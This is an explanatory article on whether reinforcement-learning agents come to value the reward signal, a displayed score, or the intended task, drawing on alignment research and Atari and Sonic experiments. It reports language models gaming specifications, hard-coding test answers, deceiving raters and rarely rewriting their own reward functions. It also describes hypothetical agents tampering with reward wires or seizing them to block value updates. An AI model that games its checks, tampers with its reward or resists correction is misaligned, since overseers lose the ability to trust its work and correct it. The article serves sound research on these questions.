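# Do trained agents value the reward signal or the score they can observe?

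## What reward training does and what an agent could come to value

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system, called an agent, to act in an environment. A rule turns what happens into a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm uses that number to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. The trained agent could come to pursue the reward itself, the outcomes its designers wanted, or some visible sign of success, such as a score on a screen.

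For example, a warehouse robot might carry parcels to a loading bay, where a sensor reports each arrival to a small program that outputs +1. A wire carries the +1 to the computer that runs the learning algorithm, and a separate line carries it to a wall screen that shows the shift's parcel count so far. The robot's camera can see the screen, but the robot has no input from the wire.

### How a reward changes the robot

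The robot's policy is the trained mapping from what it observes to what it does. In practice this is a neural network with parameters θ, which fix the probability π(a | o; θ) of each action a given an observation o. An observation is whatever reaches the network at one moment, such as a camera image, and a network with memory can draw on earlier ones too. An episode is a stretch of behaviour that shares one sum of rewards, in this case a shift. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

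G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route is worth slightly more.

REINFORCE, a simple member of the "policy gradient" group of algorithms, shows where the reward enters. The robot runs one episode with its current parameters. For every step k the algorithm computes Gₖ, the return from that step on, and then adjusts the parameters:

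θ ← θ + η Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | oₖ; θ)

A small change of θ in the direction ∇ log π makes the action just taken more likely the next time the same observation comes up. The constant η keeps the step small, Gₖ scales it, and a negative Gₖ reverses its direction. Suppose the robot turns towards the bay, drives there, drops its parcel for +1 and then bumps into a shelf just before the shift ends. With γ = 0.9, each of the first three actions gets a weight of 0.81, and the bump gets a weight of zero because no reward followed it. Many versions also subtract a baseline from Gₖ, typically an estimate of the average Gₖ from that situation. An action with below-average results then becomes less likely even if some reward came after it.

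The reward appears in this formula only inside Gₖ, not among the inputs of π. In Murphy's more general description, observations update the agent's internal state, from which the policy picks an action, while rewards go to the algorithm that changes θ. The training algorithm doesn't require the policy to observe the reward, but an engineer can add it to the observations, and some agents need it there. For example, an agent that has to find out which of several slot machines pays best must see what each one paid.

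Mikulik (2019) argued in *Utility ≠ Reward* that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, because the policy makes each decision independently of the reward signal, which the algorithm uses only between actions, and nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. In standard training, the policy does make its decisions independently of the reward signal, but the conclusion does not seem to follow. People work for a reputation after death that they will never observe, and a robot with a good enough model of the warehouse could infer that the wire exists and act to affect it. However, Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training does not tend to produce such a robot by default.

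The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. It places the computation of reward there, even when it happens inside the machine's own body, because that computation defines the task. This is a sensible way to pose a problem, but it does not prevent a robot with an arm from pulling out the cable that carries its reward signal.

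### Five candidates that agree in training

The robot could come to value any of these:

- **Delivered parcels:** how many parcels reach the bay.
- **The number on the screen:** a displayed score, and more exactly a running total, since it adds up everything earned so far.
- **The program's verdict:** whatever the reward function, as it currently runs, outputs.
- **The signal on the wire:** the number that reaches the learning algorithm.
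- **Future return:** the discounted sum of all the signals still to come.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes the "implemented reward function" from the observed reward. The function is an object, typically a program, that converts information about the state of the world into a number, and the observed reward is that number. An agent seeking reward might tamper with the function's source code or, separately, with its output. An agent could also plausibly come to value the reward mechanism itself. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that a policy can learn to pursue anything that correlates with the true goal, even when every reward in training was correct. In one scenario it cites, a system pursues the mechanism that administers its reward.

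On an ordinary shift, each parcel that goes through the bay makes the program output +1, the wire carry +1 and the screen go up by 1. The return adds up future rewards, while the running total on the screen adds up past ones. Past rewards are fixed, so if γ = 1, any action that adds to the return adds exactly as much to the number the screen will show at the end of the shift.

So we cannot tell from the training data which of the five the robot has learned to value. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the set of such goals the "training-compatible goal set". It contains every reward function under which, in every training state, the action the trained agent takes has the highest expected reward. The paper's example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin at the end of each level. "Reach the coin" and "reach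 the end" both belong to the set. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Telling apart the quantities the robot might value requires changing the warehouse. The table lists three changes that each give the robot a new option, and shows how much using that option once adds to each quantity.

| New option | Parcels | Screen | Verdict | Signal | Return |
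|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the screen: press a keypad that adds 10 to the count | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut the wire at one bay: deliver a parcel there | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change the program to accept empty boxes: drop one off | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The keypad separates the number on the screen from the other four candidates. The cut wire separates the signal and the return from both the parcels and the verdict, and the changed program separates the parcels from the verdict. The signal and the return can be separated by a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Suppose the robot must choose between one parcel within reach and three parcels that a detour delays by five steps. A robot that values the next signal takes the single parcel. With γ = 0.9, the three parcels are worth 3 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.77, compared with 1 for the single parcel, so a robot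 that values return takes the detour.

### What counts as valuing something

In behavioural terms, the robot values the number on the screen if it makes the choices that raise that number when the other things it might value favour different choices. Under the formal definition in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent has a "behavioral objective" R′ if it acts as a maximiser of R′ both in training and in new environments, while its behaviour maximises the intended reward R only in training. *Utility ≠ Reward* contrasts this behavioural approach with an internal one, which looks for the goal in the algorithm the network has learned. Mikulik preferred the internal approach because it could explain more. The behavioural approach is easier to apply, but its answers hold only for the kinds of choice someone has tried.

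The word "goal" has a related ambiguity. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes target states, which an agent's actions aim to bring about, from success metrics, the magnitudes by which the agent represents a state as valuable. Choices between the keypad and the parcels give direct evidence about an agent's target states. Any success metric has to be inferred from those choices, and a simple policy may not contain one.

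This kind of test can mislead. If the robot keeps learning after someone cuts the wire, its parameters keep changing and its later choices no longer show what it valued before the cut, so the experimenter has to freeze the policy first. The robot must also be able to tell the two bays apart. Otherwise, it will divide its parcels between them regardless of what it values.

An agent that fails in a new environment may be incompetent rather than pursuing a different goal. *Utility ≠ Reward* imagines an agent that learns to reach the exits of mazes where every exit door is red, and then meets mazes with blue doors and red objects. It might find the blue doors, go efficiently to the red objects, or twitch and walk into walls. Twitching would be evidence of a broken agent but not of any particular goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked for incompetence using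 a simulated mouse and a piece of cheese. The experimenters scored the trained policies again with a reward for reaching the corner, which training had never used, on levels where the cheese was not in the corner. The results suggested that policies that failed to get the cheese were still capable enough to head for the corner. Predicting such preferences in advance is harder. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict them from an agent's training history, in deliberately simple mazes where the goals are objects of a given colour and shape.

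In every experiment with a visible score, it is easy to confuse using the score as information with wanting it to be high. Suppose parcels sometimes jam in a chute that the robot's camera cannot see into. When the count on the screen fails to go up, the robot should go back and push. Even a robot that values only getting parcels through has good reason to watch the screen, and training will strengthen the habit. Now suppose someone rigs the screen to tick up whenever the robot stops at the wrong door, and the robot starts going there. It may want the number to be high, or it may wrongly take the rising count as evidence that parcels are getting through.

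The keypad is the better test because a count that the robot has typed in itself gives it no information about parcels. Similarly, a parent who wants a child's fever to go down gains nothing by holding the thermometer under a cold tap. But the result is clear only if the robot understands what the keypad does. A crude policy that has learned to treat a rising count as a good sign might press the keys without "wanting" the number in any interesting sense.

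### The 2019 proposal to show agents their reward

The experimental question dates from a discussion in 2019. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had analysed what happens when a trained model is itself an optimiser, with an objective that may differ from the one training selected for. Mikulik, a co-author, wrote *Utility ≠ Reward* as an informal introduction and relied on a comparison with evolution. Evolution selected humans for replication, yet people mostly care about things that resemble it, such as a family or a legacy.

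A reader of the essay asked what would change if an agent could see its reward during training. The reader expected this to improve the agent's judgement about which plans were promising, but also to make it more likely to develop goals aimed at the reward itself, and so to tamper with whatever produced it. The human equivalent would be a small light in the corner of everyone's vision that came on whenever they did something to increase the number or fitness of their descendants. People might have come to care about the light, and found out only later that some physical calculation was driving it.

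Another participant raised the practical objection that many rewards arrive only at the end of an episode, too late to show to the agent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, got a reward of zero on every step until the last. The suggested fix was to join several episodes into one long one, so the agent could see the results of earlier games while playing later ones.

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) proposes an experiment based on this idea. Researchers would train an agent whose observations include the reward from its previous step, then alter that number at test time. They would measure how far the agent continues to optimise the original reward and how far it switches to the altered one. Hubinger wanted two comparison groups: agents that never see their reward, and agents that see in advance what reward each available action would bring. He also recommended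 networks with memory, so that the agents could track rewards over many steps.

In the discussion below the post, Hubinger wrote that an agent that had internalised its goal should either do well by the old reward and badly by the new one, or do badly by both. An agent whose goal referred to the displayed number should do badly by the old reward and well by the new one. The post contained no results, but experimenters have since altered displays for both game-playing agents and language models. The design has the same problem as the rigged screen. During training the displayed number is perfect evidence about the task, so an agent that follows it after the change may still be using it as evidence rather than valuing the number itself.

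In a comment on the same post, the computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out that "RL agent" could mean either any agent produced by reinforcement learning or an agent that maximises expected reward, where the reward is one of its inputs. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, is of the second kind. Dai proposed calling the two kinds "RL-trained agents" and "reward-maximizers". Hubinger replied that he had only ever meant the first kind, and that the other usage wrongly assumed that training on reward produces an agent that tries to get reward. Dai answered that the term had originally covered any agent designed to solve a reinforcement learning problem, and that plenty of published work still describes such agents as maximising cumulative reward.

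The warehouse robot is RL-trained by definition, but finding out whether it is also a reward-maximizer requires a test like the cut wire. Dai guessed that an agent is less likely to become a reward-maximizer if it has no direct access to its step rewards during training. Hubinger's design could test that guess because one of its comparison groups never sees its reward.

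## Whether reward is a goal or only a cause of behaviour

Wei Dai's two terms leave open how often RL-trained agents become reward-maximizers. Alex Turner, who had written a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory, argued in 2022 that we should not expect them to by default. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In Turner's example, the agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza, with no pizza, than eat pizza and get no reward.

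The warehouse robot would face this choice if it could either touch a battery to the wire, which sends a +1 with no parcel, or deliver a parcel to the bay with the cut wire. A reward optimizer would use the battery. The definition covers only behaviour, so the robot could meet it without representing reward in its network. A robot that values the program's verdict would deliver the parcel, so it would not count as a reward optimizer, although in ordinary speech we might say it was seeking reward.

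### Turner's argument

Turner gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment identifies which thoughts and decisions led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. Most of those thoughts are about the friends, the shop and the slice. If the person was also thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment strengthens that thought too, and the person may gradually come to care about reward for its own sake. But reward does not automatically create thoughts about reward in someone who had none.

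He then imagines an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the routines that spotted the rubbish and picked it up. The AI has never pressed the button itself, so the reward has not strengthened any routine for doing so. Likewise, the REINFORCE formula sums only over actions that the agent took.

The AI might eventually understand what the button does. Turner argued that by then it would care about getting rubbish into bins. It could foresee that pressing the button would train it to press again and to neglect the rubbish, so it would leave the button alone. He still expected intelligent agents to develop some weaker interest in reward, as some people do.

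Turner also denied that a reward number measures how good an outcome is. Engineers often reward intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. They might give the robot +0.1 for facing the bay, though they don't value the direction it faces for its own sake.

An obvious reply is that training keeps the policies that get the most reward, so it should end with policies that want reward. Turner answered that selection for something need not produce a desire for it, using a comparison to evolution that Mikulik had also used. If the goal in every training level is also the only red object, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. This answer works only while pursuing the other goal gets as much reward as pursuing reward itself. When the program that computes the reward makes mistakes, a policy that anticipates what the program will reward can get more reward than one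 that does the job properly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a further selection argument, based on the advantage of a single goal that applies in every context.

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), Sam Ringer restated Turner's view by comparing training to dog breeding. A breeder tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the others. Eventually the dogs sit on command, though none has ever been given a biscuit. People tend instead to picture a dog that learns to sit because it wants biscuits. Ringer's comparison makes the CoinRun result less puzzling, since a reward for reaching the coin also selected for always moving right. Similarly, a model can learn to deceive human raters without wanting their approval, because training strengthens whatever behaviour they mistakenly approve.

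Like Mikulik, Ringer concluded that a model cannot want a reward it never sees, but Turner's argument doesn't depend on that claim. It does rely on the fact that a gradient step changes individual connections inside one network. The breeding analogy leaves this out, because a breeder keeps or discards whole dogs, whatever went on in their heads.

### What a reward strengthens

The original version of Turner's essay described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* that this is not true of policy gradients in general. A very simple policy shows why. Suppose the robot scores each action by a weighted sum of features xᵢ of its observation, then turns the scores into probabilities with the standard softmax function. Leaving out discounting, a step with return G changes the weight wᵢ between feature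 i and the chosen action a by

Δwᵢ = η G xᵢ (1 − π(a | o))

A feature whose weight was zero had no influence on the choice. But if it was active, its weight grows as fast as that of an equally active feature that determined the choice.

So training may turn thoughts about reward into a motive just because they are present when the behaviour succeeds, even if they didn't guide it. A robot with no concept of the wire has no such thoughts for training to strengthen, and this part of Turner's argument still looks roughly sound for agents that learn everything from scratch.

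The point about untried actions depends on what the agent tries. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. For example, value iteration keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a very rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, its value eventually reaches the agent's present location, and the agent goes to get it. Turner replied that no real agent covers every possibility like this, and that one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

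But an agent can press the reward button by accident without trying every possible action. Turner accepted that an early accidental press would make further presses more likely, and he advised keeping the button out of reach until the AI can understand its effects. That may be hard over a long training run. If the robot brushes a live contact and sends itself a +1 on one shift in 10,000, this will happen about 100 times in a million shifts, even if earlier accidents don't make later ones more likely.

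Once the agent does understand the button, it might also take control of it to stop anyone from changing its values. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope pointed out this possibility, which would be a form of power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. With control of the wire, a robot protecting its values would want to stop the updates, while a reward optimizer would send itself as many +1s as it could.

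### Agents that plan

In September 2023 Turner added another note restricting the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and its popular descendant PPO. A model-free agent acts on its observations without predicting what will follow. The essay had originally suggested that its key lessons also applied to "model-based" agents, which predict the results of possible actions before choosing one.

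Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, objected that the exception is the important case, because people plan and capable AI systems will too. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which searches through possible continuations of a game and uses a neural network to estimate how good each position is. Gwern argued that the network only saves time. A longer search reaches more finished games, where the actual result replaces the estimate, so the network's errors eventually stop mattering. Programs of this kind were known for giving up pieces or territory when ahead to make victory safer, because their reward depended on winning and not on the margin.

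Turner replied that because the trained system searches with a learned evaluator, it might still care about something that correlated with past reward, such as capturing pieces. He would agree with Gwern about a system whose strength came mainly from searching on the reward itself.

Gwern seems right about what happens as the search gets longer. However, AlphaZero's search looks for imagined final positions that the rules of the game score favourably. It has no representation of the computer that records the result, so it can never face a choice between winning and having a win recorded. AlphaZero can therefore optimise a reward function without being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

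Many planners don't consult the reward function at all when they compare plans. As the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design*, they ask a learned value function V, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state s. A common way to train it is temporal-difference learning. After each step to a new state s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes the gap between what it expected and what it found, and moves the estimate by a fraction α of that gap:

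V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The estimate can be badly wrong for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug. The brain's reward function would rate taking it highly, but many people avoid it because addiction is bad according to their learned values. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, which in effect changes their reward function to match their values.

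Byrnes agrees up to this point with Turner, who had quoted an earlier Byrnes post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, on how loosely experts talk about agents that plan to maximise reward. But Byrnes expects that if learning continues, the value function will fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes, until the agent exploits those mistakes or wireheads. Stopping the updates early might prevent this, although Byrnes thinks a single global stop would be too crude.

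Whether an agent that would avoid the button keeps its values therefore depends partly on whether it is ever pushed into using the button. If the robot never touches the battery to the wire, temporal-difference learning has no reward from that action to learn from. A few touches would raise the action's estimated value, and the robot's earlier values may not last.

### Networks that learn from reward after training

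Restricting the argument to model-free training leaves another gap, because a model-free algorithm can produce a network that plans or learns by itself. Gwern illustrated this with two slot machines. REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs to choose between a left machine that pays 1 and a right machine that pays nothing. The network learns to choose left. If someone then freezes its weights and swaps the payouts, it keeps choosing left forever.

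A network with memory can be trained on the same task while seeing the payouts it has received so far, with the machines swapped from time to time. After a swap, the network picks the wrong machine a few times, perhaps five, and then switches, even though its weights are frozen. It has learned a procedure for finding reward. Gwern concluded that we can't infer what a trained system optimises from the fact that its training algorithm does no planning.

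That conclusion is right, but the example doesn't show a reward optimizer. The payouts are the whole task here, so the network never has to choose between the task and the reward. They also show which machine is now better, just as the robot can use the count on the screen to detect a jammed parcel. Gwern added that a short rule could replace the network with a tiny fraction of the computation: keep the same machine while it pays and switch when it stops. A program that follows this rule acts as if it were pursuing reward but contains no plan for getting it.

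Language models can also adapt to feedback while their weights stay fixed. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini sometimes began to game their task specifications after repeatedly reflecting on their attempts within one context. The researchers had not trained either model on a series of tasks that could be gamed. So a system can get better at earning a reward without any update that strengthens the behaviour, a possibility that Turner's account of button-pressing leaves out.

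### Models that have read about reward

Turner asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. If training an agent to put rubbish away in a blue room does not make it want blue walls, he saw no reason to expect the training to make it want reward. This is a fair question about the rubbish robot. But a language model has already been trained on a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, including some about reward, graders and AI systems that cheat. It can therefore produce a thought like "the grader will check this output" from the start of reinforcement learning, on almost any task.

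In the 2022 essay, Turner mentioned language models only to say that he had not yet analysed them. In a later essay, he withdrew his argument that systems would not know about reward early enough for it to become their main goal. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. His reasons are that language models already have a concept of reward, that they might apply to themselves the stories in their training text about AI systems that pursue reward, and that developers could easily instruct a model to care about reward.

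Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer on its own. He would concede if a trained system chose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without being instructed or shown how to do so. The system would also have to try to influence the signal, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. This last condition makes the prediction harder to refute than the 2022 claim. A model that dropped the task whenever the grader preferred something else, but never tried to influence the signal, could meet the old definition of a reward optimizer without refuting the new prediction. OpenAI has already measured a model increasingly choosing what its grader preferred over the course of training.

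### Two meanings of reward hacking

After developers had seen many models hack their rewards, people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He replied in a later essay that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. One is what he calls reward optimisation, where a system tries to raise its reward for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the reward function so that it always outputs the largest possible value. The other is specification gaming, where a system finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program that should compute them. Turner argued that nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, which his earlier essay had never been about. He also cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model rewrote its own reward function in far fewer than 1% of trials, even after training that nudged it in that direction.

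Hard-coded test answers don't prove that a model wants reward. If they scored well in training, the update made them more common, whatever the model cared about. Even a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

However, the separation is less clean than Turner's answer suggests. Suppose one of the tests is wrong, so that a correct program fails it and a rigged program passes. The model must then choose between doing the task and passing the test. Turner's own definition involves nearly the same choice, and it did not require any representation of reward. A model that reliably rigs the program may value passing tests, or may take the tests as the best statement of what the user wants. The low rate of tampering is also hard to interpret,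 since a model that wanted reward might still avoid rewriting the function if it expected someone to notice.

### Training a reward hacker with perfect labels

An experiment with faulty tests gave some support to Turner's account of training. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems and test cases, one of which was wrong. A system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's request, told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for the wrong ones. With this prompt, the model cheated in 28% of its answers.

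The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones and used a second language model to filter out any remaining cheats. They also read much of the resulting set and removed two or three cheats that the filter had missed. This left 146 honest answers, each with the reasoning the model had written first. They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these answers with the original system prompt, and another on the same answers with the prompt deleted.

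The copy that kept the prompt cheated less than before on new problems of the same kind. The copy trained without it cheated significantly more, although every answer in its training set was honest. It cheated nearly as often as a model trained entirely on cheating answers, but one reader objected that this comparison was unfair because the cheating model had trained with the system prompt and could have learned only to follow it.

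The written reasoning is the most likely explanation. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that the model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. With the system prompt removed, the model learned to mention the tests unprompted. A model can also pick up traits from another model's output through patterns that no reader would notice, especially when the two share an origin. To check for this, the team trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had initially cheated a great deal, but in every model it ended up higher without the prompt than with it. Hidden patterns therefore probably don't explain the whole effect. Training on the answers without the reasoning would have been a more direct test, and the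 team agreed with readers that it would be valuable.

Turner took the result as support for his view that training depends on why a model acts as well as on what it does. A commenter distinguished this view from what the experiment shows, which is that the reasoning a model writes before answering affects how it behaves later. That reasoning was part of the training text, so training made those words more likely. Turner's larger claim is about the hidden computation that produces the words, and a gradient step can make the same words more likely by strengthening a different computation.

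The experiment also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on a filtered set resembles REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a cheat, since answers with zero reward add nothing to the update. But REINFORCE uses the same prompt to generate answers and to update the model. The copy that kept its prompt is closer to REINFORCE, and it cheated less. Azarbal and colleagues think their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards today. Still, the result means that a developer who checks only final answers could strengthen reasoning about the tests without noticing.

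### Reward as evidence of value

Turner holds that reward builds an agent's values without giving the agent any information, whereas the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx proposes that a reward signal does carry information. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) starts by asking what plays the part of reward in people. It would have to be simple enough for the brain to generate innately and also be what we ultimately pursue. The innate signals that food or pain trigger are simple enough, but if they were our ultimate aim, science and love would only be means of producing them. Acquired goals, such as our children's well-being, are things we ultimately pursue, but we have to learn them, and that learning already needs something to aim at.

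His solution is to treat the signal as evidence about "basic value", a quantity that the mind represents and tries to increase. He compares this to sight, where a signal from the retina updates our estimate of an object's distance, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. A manufactured reward is then like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) had already noted that people revise their beliefs about their own values, for instance when something they thought they wanted disappoints them.

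In the formal version, an unknown parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent never observes θ. It starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as signals arrive. Suppose our robot assigns probability 0.5 to empty boxes being worth delivering. It expects a +1 with probability 0.9 if they are and 0.1 if they are not. After one +1, its probability that they are worth delivering rises to 0.9. If the robot used the battery to send the +1 itself, the signal would arrive whether or not empty boxes are worth delivering, so the probability stays at 0.5.

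On the textbook reading, which de Font-Reaulx has called "constitutive", the signal is itself what the agent optimises, and the battery works as well as a parcel. Yet both kinds of agent can learn by the same rule. Temporal-difference learning converges on the right values, under standard assumptions, if the signal equals basic value on average:

E[r | s, a, s′] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

The reward signal fails if it is systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar.

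He concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because it would be fabricating evidence about its own goal. Such an agent needs a model of where its signals come from, but REINFORCE and simple temporal-difference learning use whatever number arrives and provide no such model. The conclusion also depends on the agent's initial hypotheses. Suppose one of them is that basic value is the pulse on the wire. Under that hypothesis, a pulse from the battery is genuine value, and ordinary shifts give the robot no evidence against it, since every delivered parcel sends the same pulse.

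## Displayed scores in game-playing agents

The earliest evidence about agents that can see a score comes from video games. Many Atari games print the player's points on the screen, and researchers usually reward an agent for each point, so an agent that learns from the screen image sees a running total of its reward. Most of the experiments date from 2016 to 2020, but the setup is still in use. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a game-playing model on 395 browser games, chosen partly because their scores changed often. The model saw only the screen, including any score shown there. A separate program read the score and turned its changes into reward.

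In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) were among the first to suspect that a visible score could make an agent play worse. They studied DQN, an agent that estimates the return from each available action and usually picks the highest. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks worth 448 points. A second, identical wall then appears, so the maximum score is 896. The best agents of the time scored about 450. Only the score distinguishes the second wall from the first, so an agent that had learned to rely on particular scores might fail when it saw a full wall with an unfamiliar score.

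The score pixels affected DQN's estimates, and Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent without them. However, they also saw the agent get stuck with a few bricks left while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern, so the displayed score may not be the main reason that agents stopped near 450.

### The scoreboard as a clock in Sonic

In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a character runs through each level mostly from left to right, and a panel in the top-left corner shows the score and the time. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 new ones. The panel strongly influenced the agents' choices, so the researchers trained an agent that could see only the panel. It still reached their training target of 5,000 reward. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) had set the benchmark's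 rewards at 9,000 for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed, so the agent was earning the equivalent of more than half a level without seeing the ground, the enemies or its own character.

This is possible if the agent memorises its moves. When a level unfolds the same way every time, the same sequence of button presses keeps working. A network without memory cannot count its own presses, so it needs something on the screen that shows how far it has got. With a timer, the network can learn to jump when the clock reaches 12 seconds. A score also works if the points always come in the same order. Similarly, if our warehouse robot's parcels were always on the same shelves, it could learn to go to the eighth shelf when the wall screen showed 7.

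An agent can get far in Sonic by repeating memorised moves. Nichol and colleagues wrote a script called JERK that does not use the screen and increasingly repeats the button sequences that have earned the most reward. It averaged 1,904 on the test levels, compared with 1,489 for PPO, when both learned each level from scratch. JERK scored higher even though the benchmark randomly delays some button presses by one frame to make scripted solutions harder.

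A memorised schedule is much less useful in a new level. When Song and colleagues blacked out the panel during training, average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains of about 10% are two to three times the standard deviation between runs (40), but small next to the gap between training and test performance. One likely reason they are small is that covering the panel leaves the clouds and background textures visible, and these also show how far Sonic has gone because they scroll as he advances.

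Training has no reason to prefer the more reliable features. Song and colleagues show this with a linear policy that receives the same information twice: as features f(s), which look the same in every level, and as features g(s), which look different in each. Suppose the weights w_f and w_g would each pick the best action by themselves in a training level. Then the policy

a = α w_f · f(s) + (1 − α) w_g · g(s)

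picks the same action there for every α, and earns the same reward. In a new level, w_g no longer fits, and only α = 1 is safe. For a one-step version of the problem, they prove that gradient descent from random starting weights leaves some reliance on g.

The Sonic agent's reward came from distance, not from the points on the panel. It could have stood still until the time limit if it had valued a high number on the timer, or stopped to hunt enemies if it had valued points. We would expect an agent that used the panel as a clock to run to the right, as this one did. But the experiment does not separate the score from the timer, so we can't tell how much the score contributed.

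### Hint pixels

To find out which parts of the screen affect an agent, researchers often use saliency maps, also called attention maps. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made theirs by blurring one small patch of the image at a time and measuring how much the network's output changed:

S = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Here I is the original image, I′ is the image with the blurred patch, and π_u is the list of scores the network gives the possible actions before converting the scores into probabilities. The patches with the highest S appear brightest on the map.

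The team tested the method on agents with a known shortcut. They took a strong "expert" agent and encoded its most likely next action in a few pixels at the top of each frame. They then trained new agents to copy the expert, and trained a control group the same way but with random hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents played at least as well as the human baseline. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but they could from the maps, where the hint pixels lit up only for the agents that had received real hints.

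Maps also helped non-experts. Of 31 students who watched videos of two Breakout agents, 48% judged the hint-reading agent to have the more robust strategy and 36% chose the control. After they saw the maps, 26% chose the hint-reading agent and 58% chose the control.

Good play is therefore weak evidence of which cues an agent relies on, as long as those cues stay accurate. The hint pixels are an especially clear case of an agent using a cue without wanting it, because they indicate an action and there is no "high" hint to want. Developers still guard against this kind of shortcut. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of gameplay videos that show the player's button presses on a small picture of a gamepad. They used the picture to work out the player's actions, then covered it so that the model could not read the actions from it.

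### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, trained an agent on it and found that the displayed score was often as salient as the figure the agent controlled. They considered whether the agent had learned to associate a rising score with more reward or, since the game is deterministic, had built a lookup table from scores to actions, much like the Sonic agent's clock.

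They then changed the number on the screen while the trained agent played, in four ways:

- **Resets:** the score went back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Random numbers:** every 5 to 20 steps, the score changed to a random number from 1 to 200.
- **Fixed score:** the score stayed at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- **Falling score:** the score started at 3,000 and dropped by 1 to 20 points at every step.

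On average over 50 samples of up to 1,000 steps, all four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early. The resets and the random numbers, which put the scores out of order, reduced the reward most.

The agent was clearly using the displayed score, but neither explanation fully accounts for its behavior. With only a lookup table, it would have looked up the same entry throughout a game with a fixed score and made little progress, so it must also have been using the rest of the screen. If it had treated a rising number as a sign of success, a score that fell at every step should have disrupted its play at least as much as a random one. Sudden jumps in the digits, which never occurred in training, may simply have disrupted the network.

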